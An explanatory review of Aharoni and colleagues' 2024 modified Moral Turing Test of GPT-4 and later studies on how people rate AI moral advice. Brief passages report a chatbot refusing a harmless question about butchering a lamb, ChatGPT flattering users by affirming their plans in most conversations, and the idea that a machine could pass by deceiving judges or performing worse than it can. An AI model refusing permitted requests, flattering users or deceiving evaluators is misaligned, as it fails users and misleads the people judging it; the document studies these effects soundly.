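# The modified Moral Turing Test of Aharoni and colleagues: how people rated GPT-4's moral evaluations against humans'

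## The Moral Turing Test and the design of the 2024 study

A machine passes a Moral Turing Test (MTT) if judges cannot tell its moral discourse from a human's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran a modified version on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. US adults compared GPT-4's moral evaluations (short passages saying why an act is or is not wrong) with those of university students, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's passages higher on most measures. After learning that a computer had written one passage in each pair, they identified it at a rate well above chance.

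The team, mostly based at Georgia State University, published the study in the journal *Scientific Reports* in April 2024. By then, well over a hundred million people had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. People might ask a chatbot openly moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to lock a four-year-old in her room during a timeout. They might also ask questions that don't seem moral but have moral consequences, such as which car to buy, since the recommendations affect the environment.

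### From the Turing test to the comparative test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence that relies only on what the machine communicates. A human judge questions unseen respondents, and a computer passes if the judge cannot tell its answers from a person's.

Allen, Varner and Zinser applied the idea to ethics in a much-cited 2000 article. People disagree about which moral standards are correct, so there is no agreed standard for grading a machine's answers. A Turing test restricted to conversation about morality doesn't need one, because the judge only has to say which respondent is the machine. Allen, Varner and Zinser also described a version that tests conduct. As Thomas and Hussain (2023) explain in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, the judge reads descriptions of pairs of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and the other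 by a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

Allen, Varner and Zinser themselves recognized that a machine could fail the MTT because its answers were morally better than a human's and so gave it away. They therefore added the comparative Moral Turing Test (cMTT), which asks judges to identify the less moral respondent instead of the machine. A machine passes if judges rate its moral responses as at least as good as a human's. GPT-4's answers failed the MTT but passed the cMTT. Aharoni and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic trial of either test.

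### Whether passing would show moral agency

Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed the MTT as a criterion of moral agency, meaning the capacity to act rightly or wrongly in one's own right. Arnold and Scheutz argued against it in 2016, chiefly because it rests on imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by using poor reasoning that looks human, and it might have to behave worse than it could in order to pass. They argued that basing the test on scenarios of action does not solve these problems. They proposed verification instead, which means that designers should build systems whose reasoning is transparent and accountable, and reliably indicates how the system will perform.

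Thomas and Hussain object on different grounds. They argue that calling an act wrong is a different kind of performance from doing right or wrong. Someone can correctly write that it is good of Mr. X to help Mr. Y, and yet never help anyone. A machine's conversation is therefore poor evidence of its conduct. They think the version of the test that uses descriptions of actions is little better, since a description cannot guarantee that an agent would perform the act in a real situation. Antipov (2025), who considers the test in relation to bioethics, includes AI's "lack of understanding" and the risk of software errors among the test's difficulties.

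On the other side, Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends the MTT as a good sufficiency test for whether an artificial intelligence can act morally. A machine that fails the test might still act morally, but in a way that no one would mistake for a person's. Diane Proudfoot replied to the paper in the same journal later that year, and Bohn answered in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

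Much of the disagreement is about whether observable behavior is enough, whatever produces it, and whether moral talk counts as the right sort of behavior. The second question applies directly to the 2024 study, in which GPT-4 only wrote about other people's acts. A critic who accepts Thomas and Hussain's distinction will learn little from the study about how GPT-4 would behave. Someone who shares Bohn's view has no reason to treat GPT-4's failure to pass as human as proof that it cannot act morally.

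Aharoni and colleagues did not have to settle the matter, because they measured perceived quality, which is how good raters think a passage is, rather than how good its reasoning is. They say there is reason to doubt claims that the language models of the time had moral intelligence. Their practical concern was that a model that bullshits convincingly about morality could lead people to accept bad explanations and advice. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of persuasion without regard for what is true.

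### The scenarios and the passages

The ten scenarios came from Aharoni's earlier research on two kinds of wrongdoing. A moral transgression is an act people judge wrong regardless of what authorities say, typically because it harms someone. A conventional transgression breaks a social custom without directly harming anyone. Ordinary people reliably tell the two apart, but Aharoni and colleagues thought it far from obvious that a language model could.

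Five of the scenarios were moral: a robbery at gunpoint, a charge to a credit card, an attack on a pizza boy, the shooting of a dog and the setting of a fire. The other five were conventional: trying on a shirt in a store, wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, eating with one's fingers at a restaurant, eating in the boss's office and a man wearing a skirt to work.

To collect the human passages, the team gave all ten scenarios to 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course and asked them to explain "in a few sentences" why they thought each act was or was not wrong. Two trained assessors independently scored the answers. They checked that each answer had at least 150 characters, addressed the question and gave at least one moral reason. They also rated their agreement with it on a five-point scale and its quality as high, medium or low. The study used the top-ranked answer for each scenario,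 and a third assessor broke ties.

GPT-4 received the same scenarios and question. Its answers were at first much longer than the students', so the team told it to answer as directly as possible and to stay within 600 characters, including spaces. The team used its first answer to each question without any further selection, reasoning that training on a huge body of human text had already been a kind of selection.

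This procedure favored the students. Each of their passages was the best of a large pool, judged partly on the assessors' agreement with it, and was compared with a single, unselected answer from GPT-4. The team said they did this to give their prediction about source attribution the best chance of proving false. The benefit is clearer for the quality ratings, where strong human passages made it harder for GPT-4 to get higher ratings.

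GPT-4's passages were still longer than the students', averaging 405 characters (range 331 to 467) against 324 (range 192 to 560). The team varied the line spacing to make the difference less apparent, but did not ask GPT-4 to cut further because they wanted to stay close to its ordinary way of writing. They corrected grammar in both sets and deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", since almost every GPT-4 answer began that way. Aharoni and colleagues recommend, among other changes, that later studies match length more closely and use human authors with training in ethics.

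In one scenario shown to raters, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passerby into an alley and robs him at gunpoint. The student's passage condemns the act because the robber hurt an innocent man, who would suffer greatly whether or not the gun went off. It adds that the robber meant ill from the start and took a hard-working person's money to feed his addictions. GPT-4's passage also condemns the act, but because the robber uses force and intimidation to violate the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. It treats the plan to buy drugs as making the act worse because it prolongs a cycle of addiction and harm. The passages mention many of the same facts and differ mostly in wording, with GPT-4's using more general terms and the student's focusing on this particular robber and victim.

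### Two blocks in a fixed order

Each rater completed an online survey in a single sitting. The first block was the blind rating, meaning that raters judged the passages without being told that any came from a computer. It served as the study's cMTT. Raters saw the ten pairs in random order, with the two passages side by side and unlabeled, and the team balanced which source appeared on which side. For every pair they answered ten questions, about:

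- which response they agreed with more
- which responder seemed more virtuous, the better person, and more trustworthy
- which seemed more intelligent, more rational and more fair
- which seemed more compassionate, more emotional and more biased

Raters could answer "Response A", "Response B" or "No preference", so they never graded a passage on its own. A preference for GPT-4's passage means that they thought it was better than the student's, but they may have thought both were good or both were poor.

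Between the blocks, raters were asked who they thought had written the passages. They could choose high schoolers, undergraduates or philosophy graduate students, or type in another source. The researchers deliberately left computers off the list because including AI would have suggested the idea. Any rater who typed it in unprompted must therefore have suspected it already.

The second block was the source attribution test, the study's version of the MTT. Raters learned that a chatbot trained in human language had written one passage in each pair. They saw the same ten pairs again in random order and said which passage they thought the computer had written. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained the choice in their own words. Guessing would have produced about 50% correct answers.

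Aharoni and colleagues put the blind rating first because telling raters about the chatbot beforehand would have spoiled their judgments of quality by letting opinions about computers affect them. But this order meant that by the time raters tried to identify the computer's passages, they had read every pair and answered ten questions about it, which is more scrutiny than most people give a paragraph. They also knew that exactly one passage in each pair was the computer's. Their accuracy therefore shows how well attentive people can spot a computer's writing when told to look for it, and is a poor guide to how often a reader without that warning would notice.

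The team registered two predictions on the Open Science Framework, a public archive where researchers can record their hypotheses in advance. They expected raters to judge the computer's passages significantly better in quality than the human ones, and to do no better than chance at identifying the source. If both predictions had held, GPT-4 would have passed both tests. The first held, but raters did better than chance at identifying the source.

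### The raters

Aharoni and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and sought a sample that matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. They calculated that they needed at least 197 people to detect a small to medium effect in source attribution, and aimed for 300 to allow for losses.

Of the 363 people who consented, 64 did not submit a complete survey, leaving the 299 mentioned in the paper's abstract. The team then excluded 13 more for failing check questions. Eleven people failed a question about what had happened in the scenario they had just read. The other checks were a question about the colors of the American flag and an instruction to select a particular option. The analysis covers the remaining 286 people.

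The participants' average age was 47, 51% were women and half had at least a bachelor's degree. Few used language models much. They averaged 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how often they had talked to one in the past 30 days. The political makeup of the sample is less clear. The paper describes a slight lean toward liberalism, but it prints an average of 0.88 on a scale from −3 (extremely liberal) to +3 (extremely conservative), which would indicate a conservative lean.

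### What was modified

The word "modified" in the paper's title refers to two main differences from a classic Turing test. Raters read only one finished passage from each respondent and could not ask questions. The researchers also used GPT-4's default settings and did not tell it to imitate a human. Aharoni and colleagues chose both conditions to resemble how most people use such systems, in a brief exchange much like a web search, with a model that has not been given a persona.

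The two changes probably had opposite effects on GPT-4's chances of passing as human. The lack of dialogue helped it, because conversation would have given raters more opportunities to identify it, as the paper acknowledges. The effect of not telling GPT-4 to imitate a human is less clear, because the paper gives two conflicting accounts of it. The introduction describes the default answers as harder to tell from human ones, and so as a more stringent test for raters. The discussion of limitations acknowledges that raters might have failed more often if GPT-4 had been told to write like a typical person. The second account is more plausible, since GPT-4 could then have dropped the formal vocabulary seen in the robbery passage.

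## What raters preferred and how well they identified the AI

In the blind rating, raters favored GPT-4's passages on seven of the ten qualities and had no clear preference on the other three. For each quality, Aharoni and colleagues scored a choice as −1 if the rater picked GPT-4's passage, +1 if the rater picked the student's and 0 for "No preference", then added up the scores for the ten pairs, giving a total between −10 and +10. The average for agreement was close to −2, the total for a rater who, for example, agreed more with GPT-4 in five pairs, with the student in three and with neither in two.

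| Quality | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | −3 | −2.96 |
| More rational | −2 | −2.40 |
| Agreed with more | −2 | −2.10 |
| More trustworthy | −1 | −1.54 |
| More virtuous | −1 | −1.17 |
| More fair | −1 | −1.12 |
| Better person | −1 | −1.08 |
| Less emotional | 0 | −0.34 |
| Less biased | 0 | −0.21 |
| More compassionate | 0 | 0.01 |

The team reversed the scoring for emotion and bias, so a negative number there means that raters saw GPT-4's passages as less emotional or less biased. (The journal prints the mean for bias as −21, evidently a slip for −0.21.)

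Testing ten qualities gives ten chances of a fluke, so the team set the threshold for statistical significance at 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05. The first seven qualities in the table met it, each with a p-value below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if raters had no preference. Bias (0.046) met only the usual threshold. Emotion (0.056) narrowly missed the usual threshold, and there was no sign of a difference for compassion (0.88).

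GPT-4's lead was widest on intellect and much narrower on character. The median rater picked GPT-4 as more intelligent in three more pairs than they picked the student, but as more virtuous in only one more. Some raters favored the students more often than GPT-4.

Answers to the ten questions were consistent enough that the team averaged them into a single measure of perceived quality, as planned. The median on that measure was −1.40, so the typical rater preferred GPT-4's evaluation in between one and two more pairs than the student's. Because these are net scores, different patterns of choices can produce the same score. A score of −2 could come from a rater who chose GPT-4 six times and the student four times, or from one who chose GPT-4 twice and had no preference in the other eight pairs.

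### What the "large" effect measures

Aharoni and colleagues describe the overall preference as a large effect, with r = −0.64. Because r doesn't measure the margin, this is consistent with a margin of only 1.4 pairs in ten.

It comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which the team used because the scores did not follow a normal distribution. The test ranks raters by how far their scores lie from zero, in either direction. It then compares the total of the ranks on GPT-4's side with the total on the students' side. The result, z, expresses how far that imbalance departs from what would be expected if raters had no preference. Dividing z by the square root of the sample size gives r:

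r = z / √N = −10.88 / √286 ≈ −0.64

Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, describes a common convention in which an r of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large, regardless of sign. Peres warns that these labels are rules of thumb and may not match practical importance. For example, a difference in blood sugar that is large by this convention could be negligible to a doctor.

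In this study, r is large because raters consistently leaned the same way. If all 286 had favored GPT-4 by exactly one pair, r would have reached its maximum, even though that margin is smaller than the one observed.

N is the number of raters, all of whom read the same ten pairs of passages. A high r is therefore good evidence that other US adults would prefer GPT-4 in these pairs, but much weaker evidence about other scenarios. Even the same scenarios might have produced a different result, because GPT-4's answers varied between runs and the study used only one answer per scenario. Aharoni and colleagues recommend that later studies sample several answers and several models.

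### How often raters identified GPT-4

Before the team mentioned a chatbot, only seven raters (2.5%) said that an AI had written any of the passages. The most common guess, made by 153 raters, was that undergraduates had written them, which was true of half the passages. A few more raters may have suspected an AI but not typed that in, since the list of possible authors did not include computers. Even so, opinions about AI could not have had much influence on the blind ratings.

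Raters did much better once they knew that a computer had written one passage in each pair. Most also believed it: 72% found it very or extremely believable that a computer had written some of the passages. The share who correctly picked out GPT-4's passage varied by scenario:

| Scenario | Type | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trying on a shirt in a store | Conventional | 82% |
| T-shirt at a funeral | Conventional | 81% |
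| Robbery at gunpoint | Moral | 79% |
| Charge to a credit card | Moral | 77% |
| Attack on a pizza boy | Moral | 75% |
| Eating with fingers at a restaurant | Conventional | 72% |
| Man wearing a skirt to work | Conventional | 66% |
| Eating in the boss's office | Conventional | 62% |
| Shooting of a dog | Moral | 59% |
| Setting of a fire | Moral | 58% |

These figures average about 71%, and the median rater got seven of the ten pairs right. Raters did significantly better than chance on nine of the ten scenarios. The exception was the fire scenario, which narrowly missed the corrected threshold with a p-value of 0.008. The effect size, which reflects how consistently raters beat chance, was again large (r = −0.74).

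Aharoni and colleagues also report that 80.1% of raters were right more than half the time. Some press coverage mistook this for the share of answers that were correct. Being right more than half the time required only six correct answers out of ten, which about 38% of raters would have managed by guessing. The actual share was far higher, so the ability to spot GPT-4 was widespread and did not depend on a few experts.

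The team found no significant relationship between raters' accuracy and their age, education, political ideology or recent use of language models. Few of the raters used language models regularly, so the study had limited ability to detect any advantage that regular users might have from knowing how a chatbot writes.

### Whether GPT-4 was "too good" to pass

GPT-4 failed the source attribution test after raters had judged its passages better than the students'. Aharoni told the psychology news site PsyPost that the team took the findings to mean that "people could recognize the AI because it was too good" (Dolan, 2024, *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*). Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed the comparative test because of this possibility. The study's paper is more cautious and offers perceived superiority as one potential explanation among others.

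The order of the study gives the idea some support. Raters judged quality before they heard about the chatbot, so they cannot have rated GPT-4 higher to justify a guess about the source. Their later comments are also consistent with the idea. When they explained in their own words why they thought a passage was the computer's, 68.2% mentioned at least once that it was more rational or less emotional. Rationality was one of the qualities on which GPT-4 had led most clearly in the blind rating.

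A rater could guess that a passage was written by a machine because it seemed more rational and less emotional, yet have no view on which passage had the better moral argument. This contrast between reason and emotion was also the only theme in the comments that the two coders identified with even moderate consistency, so the comments cannot show how common other reasons were.

Raters also selected from a list of ways in which the passages seemed to differ. The most common answers were word choice and length (70% each), ahead of emotion (58%) and rationality (48%). These answers point toward style, but like the comments, people gave them after learning that a computer was involved and may have been reconstructing their reasons. The 37% who cited grammar are some sign of this, since the team had corrected the grammar in both sets of passages. Length also could not have been a reliable guide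 in every pair, since a student wrote the longest passage.

Aharoni and colleagues also suggest that once raters knew about the chatbot, they may have realized that some passages had a similar structure, which could have helped them identify the AI. GPT-4 wrote ten of the twenty passages, and as many as ten students may have written the rest. A rater who recognized GPT-4's style in one pair could look for it in the others, even if they didn't think it was better.

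The comparison between the two kinds of transgression also counts against superiority as the main clue. GPT-4's lead was greater for moral transgressions, with a median of −0.90 against −0.40 for conventional ones, on a scale that now ran from −5 to +5 because each type had five scenarios. (The journal version omits the decimal points and prints −90 and −40; the preprint gives the correct figures.) The team suggests that GPT-4's justifications of the moral cases may have been more impartial and nuanced than the students'. If raters had recognized GPT-4 by its quality, they should have identified it more often in those cases, but they did so slightly less often, at about 70% against 73%.

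That argument is an inference from only ten items, and the team does not make it. The gap in accuracy between the two types is small (r = −0.14), while accuracy within each type varied by about 20 percentage points, so a different choice of scenarios could easily have reversed the gap. A better test would check whether raters who preferred GPT-4's passage in a pair were more likely to identify it correctly. The article doesn't report this analysis, but anyone could run it on the public data.

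A later experiment suggests that people identify AI-written justifications by their style. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) showed 230 people justifications for choices in moral dilemmas and everyday decisions, some written by humans and some by two older OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family. For each one, participants said whether a human or an AI had written it and whether they agreed with it. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. Their guesses depended on length, typing errors and use of the first person, none of which had a consistent effect on whether they agreed. When the researchers had a model shorten the AI's justifications and add some typos, identification became less accurate but stayed above chance.

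Aharoni and colleagues had already edited some of these clues out of the 2024 passages, but clues in the vocabulary remained. Garcia and colleagues found that words suggesting formal reasoning, such as "additionally", were typical of the AI's justifications and made participants more likely to attribute a text to AI. In the 2024 study, 79% of raters identified GPT-4's passage about the robbery, which includes a sentence beginning with "Additionally".

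Participants in the 2026 study also agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, whoever the real author was. The opposite would be more likely if people took good moral reasoning as a sign of AI. This doesn't rule out that raters identified GPT-4 by the quality of its reasoning, because the 2026 participants knew from the start that some texts came from an AI, and prejudice against AI could have lowered their agreement with anything they attributed to it. The 2024 raters didn't know that an AI had written some of the texts when they judged quality.

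On balance, the style of GPT-4's answers explains how raters identified them at least as well as their perceived superiority does, and the 2024 data cannot rule out that both contributed. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that style and quality are hard to separate, because people use word choice to judge what a message means and how good it is. A published response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), also attributes the quality ratings to style.

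### Psychopaths and moral intelligence

On a strict reading of Turing, a machine whose output matches or exceeds a person's is intelligent for all practical purposes. Aharoni and colleagues do not draw that conclusion about GPT-4's moral intelligence. They say GPT-4 could make the usual distinction between moral and conventional transgressions, but so can criminal psychopaths. They also note that GPT-4 ranked high on rationality and intelligence but not on emotion or compassion, which recalls a description of psychopaths as people who "know the words but not the music".

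The claim about psychopaths comes from Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* They asked 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy to sort moral from conventional wrongs, and found that overall psychopathy scores did not predict performance. *Psychopaths and blame*, a philosophical paper on the same research, qualifies this result by noting that prisoners with more of the emotional deficits of psychopathy did worse.

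The same paper also questions whether such tasks test moral understanding. In these tasks, a rule counts as moral if authorities cannot waive it, breaking it is especially serious, and people justify it by the welfare of victims. But these features often don't occur together. Pinching someone hurts them, yet it is plausibly less serious than parking across a freeway entrance at rush hour. If the objection is right, distinguishing moral rules from other rules in this way would be weak evidence of moral competence in anyone, including GPT-4.

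Raters found GPT-4's passages more rational than the students' and about as compassionate. On compassion, the median rating was zero and the mean was almost exactly zero. A writer who could use moral language without the feeling behind it should have done worse on compassion. Aharoni told Dolan that chatbots resemble a psychopathic personality because they seem rational and articulate but "lack the emotional checks and balances that make us moral agents". The claim that they lack these checks is about how the systems work, and ratings of ten short passages could not establish it.

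More generally, Aharoni and colleagues are cautious because language models have a very different cognitive architecture from people. A model that produces humanlike moral discourse under controlled conditions may behave differently elsewhere, and may say much less savory things. They therefore want researchers to be more precise about what it means to "understand" an action or "judge" it to be wrong, as opposed to merely using moral language. They say their data suggest only that ordinary people may treat such systems as morally intelligent.

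## Style, comparison group and later blind comparisons

The 2024 ratings show that people preferred GPT-4's passages to the students', but not why. GPT-4 may have given better reasons, or it may have put ordinary reasons into better prose. The students' passages may also have been weak.

### Whether style explains the preference

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a response to the study, appeared in November 2025 in *Scientific Reports*, the journal that had published the study. It argues that GPT-4's passages seemed morally superior because of their style. Aharoni's team does not appear to have replied in print.

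Aharoni and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They defended keeping GPT-4's answers close to its usual style, arguing that people rarely give a chatbot a word limit, and suggested that later studies might avoid the influence of wording by collecting moral responses in another form, such as illustrations. Keeping the usual style makes sense for studying how people react to a chatbot, but it doesn't help show whether GPT-4's reasons were better than the students', because a preference for its usual tone could produce the same ratings.

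Length is the easiest part of style to control. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, had GPT-4 answer 50 questions from ten advice columns. About 400 people each compared one of its answers with the columnist's, without knowing which was which. GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142, so the researchers ran a second survey with GPT-4 held to about the columnist's length. Both times, people found GPT-4's answers more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain the 2024 result, where the difference in length was much smaller.

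Participants in those surveys could not reliably identify the computer's answer, with 54% getting it right in the first survey and 49% in the second. This may be because each participant saw only one pair. The 2024 raters saw ten pairs, which gave them a chance to learn the patterns in GPT-4's answers.

Other features of style are harder to isolate. Garcia and colleagues used 60 scenarios from older research in moral psychology. Some were everyday choices, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal dilemmas, in which people would cause harm indirectly, for example by turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and toward one. In the personal dilemmas, the harm was more direct, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. They collected yes-or-no answers, with justifications, from 30 people and from 30 runs each of two GPT-3.5 models,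 text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003.

Raters saw about 45 answers each, one at a time, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. The researchers averaged the two into a single agreement score. The table combines the results for both models and shows which answers raters agreed with more, first by who actually wrote them and then by who raters thought wrote them. The numbers are Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

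| Scenario | By real source | By believed source |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice | Human (0.58) | Human (0.67) |
| Impersonal dilemma | No clear preference (0.19) | Human (0.31) |
| Personal dilemma | AI (0.49) | Human (0.50) |

In the personal dilemmas, raters agreed more with the AI's answers, but they also agreed more with answers they believed were human. Garcia and colleagues conclude that people can value AI's moral arguments while denying that AI wrote them. Their breakdown by model makes this less certain, because neither model on its own clearly produced both effects. The preference for AI answers was significant only for text-davinci-003 (0.67), and the preference for supposedly human answers was significant only for text-davinci-002 (0.84).

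It is also uncertain whether believing that an AI wrote an answer made people agree with it less. Raters guessed the source of the same answers they rated for agreement, so they may have guessed that the AI wrote the ones they already disliked. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* leaves the same question open. Mental health clinicians in that study could not tell GPT-4's psychological advice from that of experts in a Swedish newspaper column, but they gave higher ratings to advice they thought an expert had written.

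The 2026 results offer limited support for the style thesis. The surface features that helped raters spot the AI did not consistently predict agreement. Some words did predict it, but they had more to do with substance. Raters tended to agree with justifications that contained "murder" and to disagree with those that contained "lives" or "save", words that often went with weighing one death against several. They also took such words as a sign of AI, even though the models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for many. In the personal dilemmas, text-davinci-003 was less willing than people to do so, so raters who preferred its answers may have been agreeing with its verdicts.

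The experiment in which a model rewrote the AI's justifications to look human is weaker evidence than it first seems. After the rewriting, raters no longer leaned toward the AI's answers in personal dilemmas, but the researchers rewrote only text-davinci-002's answers, for which the original preference had not been significant. The rewriting also probably removed some of the reasoning, because the researchers told the model to keep the meaning but avoid abstract concepts and fit each justification into one or two short sentences of under 120 characters. This illustrates Aharoni and colleagues' point that style and reasoning are hard to separate.

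### Stronger human writers

The students in the 2024 study were beginners in philosophy, though their passages were the best of a large pool. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared language models first with a sample of Americans and then with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist.

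The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes both experiments. In the first, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants. They rated the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. In the second, 900 people rated advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but there was no significant difference in nuance. Like GPT-4, the models did well on the cMTT but fell short on the MTT, because participants in both experiments often recognized the AI's text.

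This result makes it harder to attribute GPT-4's 2024 ratings to weak competition, and it is also some of the best support for the style thesis. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which according to The Decoder could explain part of its advantage, but not all of it. A columnist who gives a reader unwelcome advice may be rated lower for warmth even if the advice is right.

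Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o's training data covered the period when at least some of the columns that Dillion's team used were published, so GPT-4o may have already seen some of Appiah's answers. Their study used only columns published after GPT-4's release and gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. The raters, who included academics and clergy, overall found GPT-4's advice about as useful as Appiah's. Prior exposure and differences in tone are therefore unlikely to fully explain such results.

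The title of the preprint by Dillion's team said that GPT-4o "outperforms" an expert ethicist. The published title says only that it "rivals" one in perceived expertise, which is closer to what ratings can establish.

### Perceived quality and sound reasoning

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, objects to using quick crowd judgments to measure ethical advice. He told Scientific American, in *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that someone who reads a question and its answers quickly might have trouble accepting a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought. Marcus called it "wrongheaded" to assume that crowd workers' average casual judgment is more reliable than Appiah's.

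Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that language models reason about morality far better than the average person does. Terwiesch, who co-wrote the study that matched GPT-4's style to Appiah's, was more cautious. He said that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade people that their ethical advice is good.

Marcus's objection is a serious problem for Hagendorff's claim if ratings are the evidence for it. It matters much less for the 2024 study, whose conclusion was about how GPT-4's passages seemed to ordinary people. Those raters were not especially casual either, since they answered ten questions about every pair, but careful reading does not replace training in ethics. But Marcus's view assumes that some people's judgment deserves more weight. Using experts instead of crowds does not remove the disagreement about moral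 standards that led Allen, Varner and Zinser to propose their tests.

One response is to ask raters about specific skills instead of overall quality. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that a model can predict people's moral judgments without reasoning well. They compare this to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. They divided moral competence into five tasks: identifying a situation's morally relevant features, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment and recognizing what further information would help.

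In their first experiment, six models from 2024 and early 2025 did these tasks for 12 scenarios taken from published research. Members of the public did the same, and the researchers kept the best human answer for each scenario. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing the sources. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. GPT-4o's score for picking out relevant features corresponds to an expected win rate of about 58% against a human answer.

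The second experiment used 12 new scenarios. The researchers removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant details. This time three of the six models were significantly worse than the humans at picking out the relevant facts. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win only about 41% of comparisons with the humans. The other three, including GPT-4o, did about as well as the humans. All six were competitive with the humans at explaining why the facts mattered and at reaching a conclusion.

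The difference matters for the 2024 study because its scenarios resemble those in the first experiment. The robbery scenario, for example, is a single sentence, and nearly everything in it bears on whether the act is wrong. GPT-4 had to explain why the act was wrong without first having to pick out the wrong from other details, which is often the harder part when someone describes a real situation at length.

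The second experiment does not independently check whether the reasoning was sound, however, because members of the public again chose the winners. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced those choices. The researchers also included answers from professional moral philosophers, and raters did not judge these significantly better than lay people's on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may have no advantage with everyday cases, or they may have one that the raters couldn't see, as Marcus would expect. Raters who compared the same two answers agreed with the majority a little over 70% of the time, but this shows only that they shared a standard, not that the standard was a good one.

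Some faults can't be seen in a single answer, even by an expert. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that language models favored inaction in moral dilemmas. They also answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically identical. A model with this bias could argue well for "no", and equally well for "no" when the question was reversed. Each answer might earn high ratings, and only comparing them would reveal the problem. The 2024 raters saw one GPT-4 answer per scenario, so they could not check whether GPT-4 was consistent.

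### Newer models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the 2024 design with a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest study, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), has a different format. The researchers asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. The researchers truthfully told them whether their advisor was an AI or a human, though only 64% of those talking to a human believed it.

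People rated ChatGPT as more rational (d = 0.98) and more trustworthy (d = 0.92) than the human advisors, and its advice as better (d = 0.89). These differences are large, and they appeared even though people knew the advisor was an AI. But the human comparison group was weaker than in 2024. The human advisors were ordinary participants, not selected for the quality of their advice, and they wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525.

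Flattery is another possible explanation. ChatGPT affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. People also found both kinds of advisor less manipulative when the advice seemed to match their own views. Flattery cannot explain the 2024 ratings, because GPT-4 had no information about the raters' views when it wrote its passages.

Conversation also changed the advice. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisors' £36. The team attributes this to the model accommodating the person it was talking to. If so, people who rate a model's isolated answers, as participants did in the 2024 study, may be judging different advice from what the model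 would give them in conversation.

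## Reliance on AI moral advice and how the study has been cited

Aharoni and colleagues warn at the end of their paper that people who regard an AI as more virtuous and trustworthy than a person might accept and act on questionable advice from it. Hardly any of the raters suspected an AI was involved until the team told them, so people who come across AI-written moral advice elsewhere may not know to be careful. The team calls for more research and for technical, legal and business measures to keep conversations with chatbots safe.

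Aharoni told Dolan that people might trust chatbots more than they should, because the systems always answer and can sound as confident as a con artist when they are wrong. But safeguards also have drawbacks. Aharoni once told a chatbot that he was a moral psychologist and asked for the pros and cons of butchering a lamb for chops, and it refused to answer.

The warning is about uncritical deference, which means accepting moral guidance without weighing the reasons given for it. The 2024 study did not measure this.

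### From approval to reliance

The raters compared prewritten passages about other people's acts. They had no decision of their own to make, and the team did not test whether GPT-4's passages changed their minds. The study also included no deliberately bad advice. Preferring the better of two passages isn't a sign of gullibility. To test for that, researchers would have to give people poor advice and see whether they took it.

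The raters also said they were rather unwilling to seek such advice. At the end of the survey they answered five questions about AI on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), with 3 meaning "somewhat":

| Question | Mean answer |
|---|---|
| How willing are you to consider asking an AI for moral advice? | 2.38 |
| How likely is it that computers could one day be more morally intelligent than people? | 2.62 |
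| How likely is it that a computer could ever become conscious? | 2.28 |
| How strongly should moral information from chatbots be regulated? | 3.44 |
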